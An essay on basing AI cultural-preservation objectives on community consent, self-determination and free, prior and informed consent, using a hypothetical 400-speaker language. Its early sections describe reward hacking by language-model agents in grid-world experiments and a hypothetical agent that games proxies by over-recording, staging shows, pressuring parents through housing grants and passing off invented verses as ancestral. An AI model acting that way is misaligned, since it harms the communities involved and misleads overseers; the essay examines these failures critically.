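# Community consent and self-determination as the basis for AI goals of cultural preservation

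## What goes wrong when an AI is told to preserve a culture

Cultural preservation is the effort to keep languages, crafts, ceremonies and bodies of knowledge from disappearing. It includes making records, such as sound archives, dictionaries, films and museum collections, and keeping a practice going among its *bearers*, the people who practise a tradition or speak a language and pass it on. Records and practice often help each other, but an AI system with the goal of preserving a culture may produce excellent records while the practice ends. One proposal for avoiding this makes success depend on what the bearers themselves choose.

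Officials already recommend AI for this work. In *International Day of the World Indigenous People*, his message as UN Secretary-General, Guterres (2025) said that AI "can help preserve endangered languages and oral histories", provided that Indigenous Peoples take part. *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI*, from the UN's department for economic and social affairs (UN DESA), treats documenting endangered languages as a contribution to reviving them, an assumption that needs checking. *As climate and conflict collide, Indigenous leaders confront overlapping crises* (Paterson and Phillips, 2026) reports that AI was on the agenda when the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, met in July 2026. In the United Nations transcript of the panel, the chair and the European Union both count language revitalization among AI's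 opportunities, but other speakers were warier. The Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista said that computer scientists and linguists lead many of these projects and that few fluent speakers shape them. An organisation of Khanty, Mansi and Nenets people from Russia said that AI should not replace speakers or teachers. Most of the speakers had tools in mind, such as translators and speech recognisers, rather than an agent that runs a whole preservation programme.

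### Objectives, rewards and proxies

An AI *agent* is a system that takes actions, one after another, in pursuit of a goal. Its *objective* is that goal in the form the system actually works towards. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, the form is numerical: the agent receives a *reward*, a number that rates how it is doing, and learns to act so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, compares the agent to a mouse in a maze with food and traps. After very many mazes the mouse settles on whatever combination of moves brings the most food and the fewest traps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the quantity that the agent maximises as an expected sum,

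$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Whatever the designer cares about has to get in through $R$.

Most of what people care about does not come as a number. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore uses two reward functions. The true one, $r^*$, ranks outcomes as the designer would, but nobody can write it out in full. The agent instead picks the course of action with the highest expected value of $\hat{r}$, a *proxy*, or measurable approximation of $r^*$, much as exam marks are a proxy for learning. Whether $r^*$ is also high depends on how closely the two functions still agree about the outcome the agent reaches.

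*Goodhart's law* says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once somebody makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern in 1997, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo record in *Goodhart’s Law*. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart was not arguing against targets in general. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the effect into several kinds, but in its general form, optimising the proxy destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. They retell the (possibly invented) story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people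 to breed cobras. They add that the importance of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they think it matters so much for AI.

Very small-scale experiments with language models provide evidence for this. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put four models from 2025 into simple grid worlds. Each world had a reward that the agent could collect, and some had a separate hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered to it, and a certain square makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward there and 3.41 on the hidden score. In another world, designed as a boat race, the same model stepped on and off a single rewarding tile and never finished the lap. Çağatan and Zhao had told the models nothing about the purpose of the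 game, so they also tested whether clearer instructions would help. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct, one of the weaker racers, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, but a sibling model that reasons at length before acting had reached 48.42 without any instructions. Clear instructions and a better model both help, but neither guarantees that an agent will do what its designers wanted. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

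### Four hundred speakers

A hypothetical language has 400 speakers, the youngest aged 45. Their children and grandchildren understand a few words or none. If nobody else learns it, the last speaker will die in about fifty years. A ministry of culture puts an AI agent in charge of preserving the language, and gives it a budget and the power to hire staff, book halls, write to households and advise on grants. The agent has a *preservation objective*, a goal that scores an AI system on whether a culture or practice continues. The ministry still has to specify how it will calculate the score.

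Suppose it counts hours of recorded speech, year by year. That is a reasonable thing to count, since linguists need recordings and teachers can use them. The agent pays every speaker to record for two hours a day, 250 days a year, which yields 200,000 hours annually. It transcribes and indexes the lot. Before long the archive holds nearly every word and construction the speakers use, and there is not one new speaker. (A very patient agent might raise new speakers in order to record them later. Longer sessions with the present ones are cheaper and show up in this year's score.)

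Suppose each speaker has ten hours a week for the language, and records for $x$ hours and teaches younger relatives for the rest. Recordings improve the teaching by supplying material for lessons, so let the week's value for passing on the language be $(10 - x)(1 + x)$. This value is 10 with no recording and 28 at three hours. It peaks at 30.25 when $x$ is 4.5, then falls to zero at ten hours. The score, which is just $x$, rises throughout. A weak agent that could persuade people to record for three hours a week would do real good, and the ministry would conclude that its measure worked. A more persuasive agent would push them to ten hours, leaving no time for teaching. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in AI training, where a high proxy reward goes with genuine quality early on, until strong optimisation breaks the link.

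The outcome is an *archiving failure*, in which people record a practice, do nothing to help its community keep practising it, and count the records as preservation. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) says a language lives where people speak it every day, at school, in hospital, in court or at home, and not in an archive. The article also reports that Marco Martínez, an activist of the Ayuujk people in Mexico, warns against believing that a language revives automatically once an AI system has learned it. He thinks this belief draws attention away from language planning and from passing the language on to the next generation. If the ministry's agent used its 200,000 hours to train a chatbot with perfect command of the language, it would have built a remarkable archive, but the youngest speaker would still be 45.

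If the ministry counts public performances instead, the agent looks for material that it can stage cheaply and often: a dozen songs, two short tales and a wedding dance, forty minutes in all, every evening of the tourist season. The performers need not speak the language, because they can memorise the words. They perform the wedding dance without a wedding, and a singer who would once have added a verse about a neighbour now has to keep to the programme. This is *museumification*, the turning of a living practice into a fixed display for outsiders. The idea is much older than concerns about AI. In a passage from his 1989 work, reproduced on the web page *Museumization*, MacCannell says that the best sign of modernity's victory over other ways of life is their artificial preservation and reconstruction, more than their disappearance. Alivizatou's *Intangible Heritage and Erasure* reports a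 related complaint from critics of UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible heritage, who accuse it of institutionalising culture as a set of endangered and disappearing ways of life. Such treatment harms a language more than a dance, because very little of a language's everyday use can be staged. The Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, whose argument AIthropology Lab summarises, observes that a dance happens at a particular moment, whereas a language is present in waking, quarrelling, silent thought and dreams.

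An agent can raise the number of speakers by certifying anyone who can manage fifty phrases, even though this number seems a much better measure because it should rise only when somebody learns. If the ministry insists on a proper test, the agent turns to the families. Children learn a language well at home, so on the agent's advice the housing grant comes to depend on what people speak there. Parents who slip into the national language get weekly reminders, and schools report which children answer in it. After fifteen years there may be 600 fluent speakers, and in a plain sense the language has survived. But parents have lost the say over how they talk to their own children, and the children may drop the language when the grant stops. Better measurement would not have prevented this, because the count was accurate and the language did continue, but the objective did not include what the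 families wanted.

All of these outcomes are cases of *perverse instantiation*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI satisfying the criteria of its goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal" (quoted in Wolf-Brenner). Bostrom's example is an AI with the goal of making people smile, which paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The standard view, given in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, is that a clever AI would realise what the programmers meant but would still pursue the smiles, because those are its goal. Reward hacking, the general term for exploiting gaps in an objective, requires neither deception nor an intent to evade evaluation, according to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software engineering. The ministry's agent could honestly report everything it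 did and still receive the highest score.

Wolf-Brenner reasonably objects that the definition is too vague to use. People use such systems to find solutions they had not thought of, so they cannot have intended those solutions. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that its makers had not foreseen, and no one calls that a perversion of their goal. Likewise, if the agent discovered that a certain card game gets grandmothers and grandchildren talking for hours, the ministry would be surprised and pleased. The programmers' intentions are a poor way to distinguish the card game from the housing grant, if only because the officials who commissioned the agent may have intended the nightly show.

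### The bearers' choice as the measure

The ministry could keep its method and fix the score, for example by capping the recording hours and counting only speakers under ten. Marklund and colleagues grant that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by modifying the objective. But they also prove that, for a sufficiently capable agent and under conditions they specify, a fixed objective based only on outcomes is safe only if the designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information about what they really want. That result concerns systems far more powerful than a language programme needs, so it should not weigh much here. The time it takes to notice the problem should weigh more. If the ministry sees excellent scores for twenty years before it notices, the youngest speaker will be 65, and no speaker is likely to raise another child in the language.

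The alternative is to change whose judgement the score reflects. A *consent-grounded objective* makes successful preservation depend on what the culture's bearers choose or agree to. In its strongest form, success is whatever they freely choose. The proposal borrows from free, prior and informed consent, the norm that outsiders need a community's uncoerced agreement before they act, and from the CARE principles, a 2019 standard for governing Indigenous data. The 400 speakers might ask for a nursery staffed by grandmothers, forbid all recording at funerals and accept two shows a year. They might also send the agent away. According to AIthropology Lab, Aguilar Gil asks whether AI is necessary at all and holds that communities themselves must answer. Under such an objective, the endless recording sessions, the tourist show and the pressure on parents count as failures unless the speakers want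 them.

This is harder to write as an objective than to state. Someone must decide who chooses. The 400 speakers carry the language now, but the grandchildren who would have to learn it are not yet among them, and a council that signs on everyone's behalf may represent few people. The designers must also decide what role consent plays in the objective. It could be a permission the agent needs before acting, evidence of what is good for the community, or what earns the reward. If it earns the reward, Goodhart's law applies again, because the agent is rewarded for anything that produces consent, including changing what people want. The agent might even infer the speakers' answer from old interviews instead of asking them. And the 400, knowing all the facts, may decide to let the language end with their own generation. That would count as total failure under an objective based on continuation,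 but as success under one based on their choice, provided the choice was free, and the designers would have to explain how they would know that it was.

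## Self-determination as the measure of success

If the ministry let the 400 speakers decide what counts as preserving their language, it would be respecting their *self-determination*. Under this right, according to the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic Social Cultural Rights*, all peoples "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". That covenant and another on civil and political rights, both from 1966, have the same first article. Its later paragraphs, reproduced from the second covenant in the collection *Self-Determination*, require states to promote the right and forbid anyone to deprive a people of its means of subsistence.

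In 2007 the General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Its article 3 has the same wording, with "Indigenous peoples" in place of "all peoples". Other articles apply the right of self-determination to culture. Indigenous peoples may practise and revitalise their traditions, pass on their languages and control their heritage, and no one may force them to assimilate. None of these articles obliges a people to keep its culture.

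### Autonomy, consultation and preferences

Self-determination belongs to a group and is distinct from the autonomy of its individual members. A grandmother exercises her autonomy when she refuses to let the agent record her. When the speakers together close all funerals to recording, they exercise self-determination, and their rule binds a grandson who wanted a film of his grandfather's burial. Article 35 of the Declaration lets Indigenous peoples determine what individuals owe to their communities, although article 46 requires them to respect everyone's human rights in doing so. The Human Rights Committee, in *General Comment 12* (1984), called self-determination an essential condition for guaranteeing individual rights. That may well be true of peoples under foreign rule, but it does not settle whether the speakers' rule should override the grandson's wishes.

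A ministry can also consult the speakers and then do as it had planned. That falls short of article 19, which requires states to consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. The Asia Pacific Forum describes the duties to consult and to obtain consent as crucial elements of self-determination. Self-determination goes further, because consent only responds to someone else's proposal. Under article 23, Indigenous peoples may set their own priorities for development, so the speakers could raise a matter the ministry never put to them, such as why the money is not going to a clinic.

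Self-determination is also different from getting what one wants. The agent might correctly predict that the speakers would like a nursery and open one without telling them. They would have what they wanted without having decided anything. Or the speakers might decide on a nursery themselves, put it in the wrong village and complain about it for years. An objective based on satisfied preferences would rate the first nursery higher, even though only the second was the speakers' own decision.

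The legal right to self-determination is not a sufficient basis for a consent-grounded objective. It belongs to "peoples", a word that neither covenant defines, and many bearers are not a people, such as the lacemakers of one valley or 400 speakers within an Indigenous nation of 30,000. The right is also hard to enforce. According to *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right*, the African Charter and the two covenants are the only human rights treaties that proclaim it, and people have limited means of bringing a complaint over it. The designers of a preservation objective therefore need a reason to defer to bearers that holds even where the law does not apply.

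### The argument

One such reason takes four steps.

1. A practice has its value largely as its bearers' own.
2. The bearers are the best judges of whether a changed practice is still theirs.
3. Their free choices express that judgement.
4. So designers should define the success of a preservation objective by those choices.

This would explain why the nightly wedding dance failed even though every step was correct, and why a wedding dance with new steps might not fail. But each premise is open to challenge, and the conclusion does not strictly follow from them.

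### What a culture is worth, and to whom

The Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka gives the best-known account of why a culture matters to its members in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He starts from individual freedom. To be free, people need options, and they need to see why an option might be worth taking. A *societal culture*, which spans education, religion, work and leisure, supplies these options and gives them their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture* illustrates this with the philosopher Michael Walzer's example of bread, which may be the staff of life, the body of Christ, the symbol of the Sabbath or a means of hospitality. What a person can do by offering bread depends on which of these it is. The University of Regina's *Sociology 304* quotes passages in which Kymlicka adds that a culture gives people an anchor for their identity and a secure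 sense of belonging. A state that wrecks a people's schools and institutions therefore damages its members' ability to choose.

This only partly supports the claim that a practice has value largely because it is its bearers' own. On Kymlicka's account, individuals need *a* working context of choice, and the grandchildren of the 400 speakers may already have one in the national language. Watson (2016), in *Autonomy, Neutrality, and Justice*, argues similarly that in most real cases, either people can have the supposed benefits of preservation without preserving the language, or preservation would interfere too much with individual choice. Callan, in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, finds Kymlicka's original 1989 argument seriously underspecified and thinks the 1995 version solved some problems but created others. The 400 speakers think of the language as part of who they are,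 which is simpler and better support for the claim. Davis (2026), in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, holds that such a feeling deserves respect, that preservation almost never succeeds without it, and that it is arguably reason enough for outsiders to help.

But outsiders have interests too. In the preamble to the Declaration, the General Assembly called the diversity of cultures "the common heritage of humankind". Davis gives examples of what others might lose. The grammar of some languages requires speakers to show how they know what they are saying, which linguists might have thought impossible if they had never encountered such a language. The Haunóo, farmers on the Philippine island of Mindoro, have forty expressions for types of soil. Folk remedies based on the rosy periwinkle led drug researchers to vinblastine, which doctors use to treat Hodgkin's disease.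 If all this has value for everyone, it is not obvious why 400 people should make the final decision about it.

Most of the reply comes from Davis. Scientific interest justifies recording a language carefully, but not the much greater effort of keeping it in daily use. It would also put the languages with the oddest grammar ahead of those whose speakers care most. So an agent that put outsiders' interests first would have good reason to build the ministry's archive and stop there. Such interests may justify offering money or a linguist's time, but it is hard to see how they could justify making somebody raise a child in a particular language. The premise therefore survives the objection, provided it keeps the word "largely".

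### Judging whether a changed practice is still theirs

Davis asks whether anyone should weep over how much English has changed since Chaucer. Most people would say no, surely in part because English speakers never felt they had lost their language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the political theorist James Tully, who holds that members continually contest and renegotiate their cultures, and Seyla Benhabib, who thinks it is mostly outside observers who impose unity on a culture. If they are right, an agent that scored the 400 speakers on their resemblance to recordings from 1975 would penalise a singer for adding a verse about a neighbour, even though singers in that tradition used to do exactly that.

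But the bearers may disagree. Some will say that the song is still theirs when played with an electric guitar, and others that it is not. Those who control a community's institutions may also speak over the rest, as men historically have over women. Such disagreement suggests that an agent cannot simply look up the bearers' judgement, but it does not show that anyone else would judge better. If the ministry overruled both camps, it would only add the opinion of people who do not sing the song. The community needs some way to reach a decision, and who may speak for it is also a hard question.

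Loss of knowledge is the more awkward objection, because an outsider may know more than the community. Davis describes Joubert Yanten Gomez, a young Chilean of Selk'nam descent who taught himself the Selk'nam language about forty years after its last native speaker died. People who revive languages often partly invent them. For example, Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and his collaborators had recently created much of the Hebrew that people spoke in 1920. A linguist with good archives might well know better than the revivers how their great-grandparents spoke.

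That is expertise about a historical question, though. Whether the revived language belongs to the people who now speak it depends partly on their taking it up as their own. A scholar of biblical Hebrew could have told the speakers of 1920 that a word was new, but that expertise would not have qualified the scholar to tell them the language was not theirs.

The two questions are sometimes connected. The agent might find a gap in an old wedding song, compose the missing verses and pass them off as ancestral. If the speakers then adopt the song because they think their great-grandparents sang it, their judgement that it is theirs rests on the agent's deception, and it would be wrong to count it as a success. Bearers are the best judges when they can find out what has changed, and the archive can help them do that.

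### Choices that do not show what people think

Davis lists states that punished people for using their own languages, namely England (Irish and Welsh), the United States (Native American languages) and Turkey (Kurdish). A parent who stopped speaking Welsh to spare a child a beating made a choice, but it was not a judgement on Welsh. The same is true of choices made under milder pressure. A family may switch to the national language because employers require it, and people who have long had poor options may come to want only what they can get.

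One can fairly reply that the premise covers only *free* choices. But if officials may call a choice unfree whenever they dislike it, the bearers decide only when they agree with the officials. The conditions for a free choice therefore have to be set before anyone knows what the bearers will choose, and the norm of free, prior and informed consent is an attempt to state them. An agent that finds the bearers were pressured leaves the decision with them only if it works to remove the pressure and asks again, rather than replacing their answer with its own guess.

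There is a further difficulty which needs no pressure at all. Suppose that 100 households among the speakers have small grandchildren. Teaching a child the language costs a household effort worth 3 units, and the child gains 0.1 for every *other* household that also teaches, since a language is more use with more people to speak it to. If $n$ others teach, a household's net gain from teaching is

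$$0.1n - 3,$$

which is positive only when $n$ is above 30. If all 100 teach, each household is 6.9 better off than if none does. But a household that expects only ten others to join in faces a loss of 2 and will sensibly decline. An agent that visited the households one by one could collect 100 free and well-informed refusals, and might conclude that the speakers had let the language go. What the refusals show is that each household expected the others to refuse.

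The agent could instead ask each household whether it would teach if at least 60 others did. The gain would then be at least 3, and every household could say yes. Self-determination can achieve here what separate individual choices cannot, because the speakers can commit together. Watson discusses collective action problems of this kind and is unpersuaded that they often justify coercion. A conditional pledge largely avoids that worry because it coerces nobody who declines to sign it. The premise holds in a narrower form, which is that free choices express the bearers' judgement when people can make them jointly as well as one at a time.

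### A right to decide badly

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Suppose the speakers vote to sell the old dance costumes to pay for a roof, and regret it within the year. If success is whatever they chose, the sale was a success and their regret makes no sense. But people who deliberate about their traditions are trying to get something right, and they know they may fail. Their right to make the decision doesn't guarantee that they will decide well.

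The General Assembly was more hopeful in the preamble to the Declaration, where it said it was convinced that control over developments affecting them would enable Indigenous peoples to maintain and strengthen their cultures. This prediction may hold in general and still fail in the one place where an agent works.

The best reply is to define only the *agent's* success by the bearers' free choices, without claiming that those choices are always good for the language. Similarly, a lawyer who gives an informed client honest advice and then settles on the client's instructions has done her job, even if a trial would have gone better. Scoring the agent on the wisdom of those choices as well would let it raise its score by overriding decisions it thought foolish, with no check on that judgment except its own estimate.

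One drawback is that the ministry can no longer learn from the agent's score how the language is doing, and must find that out separately. Some mistakes also cannot be undone. The youngest speaker is 45, so a ten-year delay may be one of them, and the agent ought at least to say so plainly before the speakers vote. The bearers' choice still seems acceptable as a measure of the agent's work, but the stronger claim that preservation consists in whatever they choose does not.

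### Survival as a goal

Many threatened communities want a fair chance to choose, and they also want their culture to continue after them. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition*, defends this wish and thinks that Kymlicka's argument doesn't account for it. Taylor writes that Kymlicka's reasoning may work for living people who can flourish only within a culture under pressure, but that it cannot justify measures to secure the culture's survival through "indefinite future generations".

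Taylor's main case is Quebec, whose government barred French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and outlawed commercial signs in other languages. Taylor argues that such policies for survival "actively seek to create members of the community". The laws are meant to ensure that people in the future will want to speak French, which goes beyond keeping the language available as a public resource, like clean air, for anyone who cares to use it. He thinks a liberal society may pursue this goal if it respects those who do not share it and protects fundamental liberties, such as free speech and the free practice of religion. He does not count choosing the language of a shop sign among these liberties, so he thinks a government with strong reasons may restrict it.

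The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Struggles for Recognition*, answers that "the ecological perspective on species conservation cannot be transferred to cultures". A warden can protect a herd of antelope without their agreement, but a tradition continues only if the people who grow up in it find it convincing and choose to carry it on. The state can make this possible, and Habermas accepts subsidies, self-administration and special moral claims for endangered Indigenous cultures. But the state cannot guarantee the result, because a guarantee would take away the members' "freedom to say yes or no", which they need to make the heritage their own. On this view, the ministry's agent also defeated its own purpose when it used its housing grant to bully parents.

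Habermas seems right about guarantees, but he makes too much of conviction. A three-year-old in a nursery with her grandmother learns the language before she can accept or refuse it, as every child learns a first language, and in that sense all parents create members. The important thing is whether she can later leave the community. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, some Amish communities in the United States won the right in the 1970s to take their children out of school at 14, arguing that children who stayed until 16 were more likely to leave. That policy secured the communities' survival partly by making children less likely to leave, whereas a nursery that adds a second language to the national one gives a child more ways to live.

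The 400 speakers may therefore choose survival as their goal, as Quebec did, and an agent with a consent-grounded objective would help them pursue it. But in thirty years the children from the nursery will be bearers of the language too. If the present speakers' choices count because the language is theirs, the children's choices will count for the same reason, and a vote by their grandparents cannot commit them to keeping it.

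## Free, prior and informed consent

*Free, prior and informed consent* (FPIC) is collective agreement that a community gives without pressure, before a decision is made, and with adequate knowledge. It is the most developed attempt to define what makes a community's choice free. In ICT's *Indigenous leaders at UNPFII underscore the need for genuine consent*, Albert Barume, the UN special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, describes FPIC as redress for generations in which others made decisions for Indigenous peoples. Many of the disputes that shaped FPIC concerned mining and logging, so parts of it fit a language programme awkwardly.

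Two UN bodies have worked out what the norm requires in practice. *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, is a general study of the norm and its basis in human rights law. *Orientações sobre o direito dos povos indígenas ao consentimento livre* (2026), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, gives more practical guidance for states and companies, drawing on submissions from more than a hundred governments, companies, Indigenous organisations and others.

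### What each word requires

Consent is *free* when nobody has obtained it through threats, bribes, harassment or manipulation. The Expert Mechanism counts indirect pressure as coercion too, and says a consultation must not restrict people's access to services and rights they already have. So the ministry may not hint that the village clinic depends on the community's answer. The Working Group also rules out gifts and payments while a community is deciding, and benefits aimed at a few people to win them over. The community can still negotiate the terms of the project itself, such as wages for recording.

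As a rough test, consent is free if the speakers could refuse and be no worse off than if nobody had asked. Consent given under the threat to the clinic fails this test, but the test doesn't account for poverty. A speaker with no other income will find it hard to turn down a wage for recording, even if the ministry has threatened nobody. The Expert Mechanism warns against practices that divide communities under economic duress, but it does not treat their consent as void. That seems right, since otherwise no poor community could give valid consent. But it means that consent can count as free even when people had few options.

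Consent is *prior* if the community gives it before officials issue permits, sign contracts or even carry out surveys. The Expert Mechanism wants consultation to begin while a proposal is still at the design stage, with enough time for people to absorb the information and decide in their own way. A ministry that asks whether to switch on a finished agent has asked too late, because it has already chosen the objective. If the speakers want a nursery instead of an archive, they need to be able to say so while their answer can still change the plan.

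For consent to be *informed*, the proposer must disclose the project's nature, size, pace, scope and reversibility, the reasons for it, and all the harm it could do. The Working Group adds to this list the project's owners and funders, the alternatives, and the option of not doing the project. The information must be in a language and form that people understand, which may mean a talk or a radio programme instead of a document. Indigenous contributors to the guidance complained that companies often hand over technical papers and a list of benefits, and leave out the risks. The Working Group therefore wants communities to have independent advisers of their own choosing, and wants the record of a decision to include evidence that people understood the likely effects, not just that they received the information.

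It is hard to get consent that is both early and well informed. In the first month, the ministry can promise the speakers a real say but can tell them very little about an agent that nobody has built yet. A year later it can tell them a great deal, but by then it will have spent most of the budget. The ministry should therefore ask for consent several times, first to explore the idea, then to run a small trial, and finally to run the full programme. The speakers must be able to stop the project at each stage.

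*Consent* is a decision that the community reaches through its own institutions. The Expert Mechanism requires an explicit statement of agreement, so silence does not count as consent. Deciding who may make that statement is difficult. The community can agree, refuse, agree on conditions, or ask for more time. It can also decline to be consulted at all, which the Working Group tells companies to treat as a refusal.

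### How it differs from a patient's consent

FPIC closely resembles informed consent in medicine. A surgeon explains the operation, its risks and the alternatives, including no operation, and the patient may refuse or change her mind. But the patient alone decides about her own body. FPIC protects collective rights, so the Expert Mechanism holds that individual members of a community cannot exercise it. The agent may therefore work in a speaker's village even if she opposed it. The Working Group accepts that consent need not be unanimous, but it says that a common principle among Indigenous peoples is to give greater consideration to those who stand to suffer most, even if they are a minority.

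Community consent should not replace individual consent, so a grandmother may still refuse to be recorded after the assembly has approved the programme. An AI agent that works with people's voices, homes and children needs both, so an objective grounded in consent should check for each person's agreement as well as the assembly's vote.

A competent adult's refusal of medical treatment is generally final, even when she will die without it. Whether a people's refusal is also final depends on which law applies and how one reads it.

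### The legal sources and whom they bind

The central text is the UN Declaration of 2007, reprinted in the Department of Justice Canada's *The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2020). Article 19 addresses FPIC for laws and administrative measures, and article 32 has similar wording for projects that affect Indigenous lands or resources. Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property that others took without FPIC, which might well apply to a funeral song that a ministry recorded without asking. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their heritage and traditional knowledge, and does not mention consent. Control is arguably the stronger idea, because it implies that outsiders need permission and also covers what a people does with its songs when no outsider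 has proposed anything.

The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, so it does not bind states by itself. The Expert Mechanism argues that the Declaration's consent provisions create no new rights and only apply existing treaty rights, such as self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination, to the situation of Indigenous peoples. The Working Group adds that the UN committees overseeing those treaties now use the Declaration to interpret them. A state's legal obligations depend largely on the treaties it has joined, so it is too simple to call FPIC a binding obligation under international law, as the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues did according to a University of Colorado brief on one of its sessions.

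One such treaty is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), from 1989. It binds only the 24 states that have ratified it, according to Native News Online. Article 6 requires governments to consult in good faith, "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". The Expert Mechanism thinks the Declaration requires more than the Convention does, at least as some Latin American governments have interpreted the Convention.

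The Saramaka, a people descended from Africans who escaped slavery, took Suriname to court when it had not ratified Convention 169. Between 1997 and 2004, the government had issued at least four logging concessions and a number of mining concessions inside their territory. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied on the right to property in the American Convention on Human Rights to hold that Suriname must let the Saramaka participate effectively in any logging or mining plan in their territory, give them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have independent experts assess the environmental and social impact before it issues a concession. For large-scale projects with a major impact on the territory, Suriname must also obtain their free, prior and informed consent. The judgment binds Suriname and guides the Court in cases against other parties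 to the American Convention.

The 2018 study and the 2026 guidance are not binding, but a lender can turn such standards into obligations by contract. The Expert Mechanism reports that the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that funds private companies, makes some funding conditional on documented consent, and that its standard covers the commercial use of cultural heritage. Whoever pays for the ministry's agent could impose the same condition. Some states, including the Philippines, have also written consultation or consent requirements into national law, with varying success. The law on Indigenous peoples does not cover the lacemakers of one valley, but UNESCO asks states for evidence of consent from any community whose practice they nominate for its heritage lists.

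### Is it a veto?

The wording of articles 19 and 32 of the Declaration supports reading FPIC as only a duty to seek agreement in good faith. States must consult "in order to obtain" consent, which makes consent the purpose of the consultation but does not guarantee it. Convention 169 similarly describes consent as an "objective", and the UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for companies, describes consultation "with a view to obtaining" consent. The drafters of the Declaration used stricter wording where they wanted a flat ban. Article 10 states that "No relocation shall take place without" consent, and article 29 is nearly as strict about hazardous materials. Article 46 also allows legal limits on the Declaration's rights where these are strictly necessary to protect the rights of others or to meet the most compelling needs of a democratic society.

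The opposing side can cite the same flat bans, as well as the Saramaka judgment, in which the Inter-American Court separated the duty to consult from the duty to obtain consent and ordered Suriname to secure the people's right "to give or withhold" consent "when necessary". A simpler argument is that agreement means little if people could not have refused. First Nations in Canada signed agreements covering 198 mining projects between 1975 and 2015, and the Expert Mechanism notes that they sometimes did so for projects they did not want but believed they could not refuse. In a Norwegian case, the Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of its ruling, although the Parliament had not consented. People who object have good reason not to participate if their participation can count against them.

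The wording of articles 19 and 32 does not settle the dispute, because it does not cover the case where a state honestly seeks consent and fails to get it. In its 2018 study, the Expert Mechanism proposed a sliding scale, on which consent becomes mandatory once a project is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's life or land. A state that wants to override a refusal must prove that it meets strict conditions, and neither private gain nor public revenue is a sufficient reason. The Expert Mechanism also says that arguing about a "veto" undermines the legitimacy of FPIC, and that a state which goes ahead without consent enters "a legal grey area".

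The Working Group took a firmer position in 2026. It rejects the idea that consent is unnecessary, or that a refusal has no force, below some level of harm, and it tells states not to use proportionality tests to justify proceeding without consent. But it also says that FPIC is not an unconditional right to block a project for ever. A refusal is a people's judgement on one proposal at one time, and the community decides whether and when the proposer can return with a revised plan. This removes much of the confusion over the word "veto", which can mean stopping one plan now or stopping every such plan permanently.

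The Working Group is less convincing when it says that the courts never laid down a general threshold. In a later interpretation of its Saramaka judgment, the Inter-American Court said that a state may have to obtain consent "depending upon the level of impact" of the activity. That is hard to read as anything but a threshold, at least for projects on Indigenous land. The 2026 guidance is better understood as a proposal for how the law should develop, with considerable support from UN treaty committees.

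The dispute matters less for a preservation objective than for a mine. A government can argue that other citizens need the copper from a mine. If the 400 speakers refuse a programme to preserve their language, it is hard to identify anyone whose need is compelling enough to justify imposing it on them, since the scientific interest of outsiders is too weak a reason. The designers can therefore treat a refusal as final for that proposal, even while the legal dispute is unresolved.

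### Conditions, renewal and withdrawal

People who consent to a thirty-year programme have a long time to change their minds. The Expert Mechanism says that consent must be "ongoing", with points for review and renewal that the parties set in advance. A general statement of consent does not meet the standard if it ignores the different phases of a project or its full scope and impact. The Working Group wants agreements to include deadlines, budgets, independent monitoring and the conditions for suspending or ending the project. A proposer that breaks a condition may have to change, suspend or end the project, and repair the damage. For example, if the speakers allow recording everywhere except at funerals and the agent records a funeral, the proposer may have to do more than apologise.

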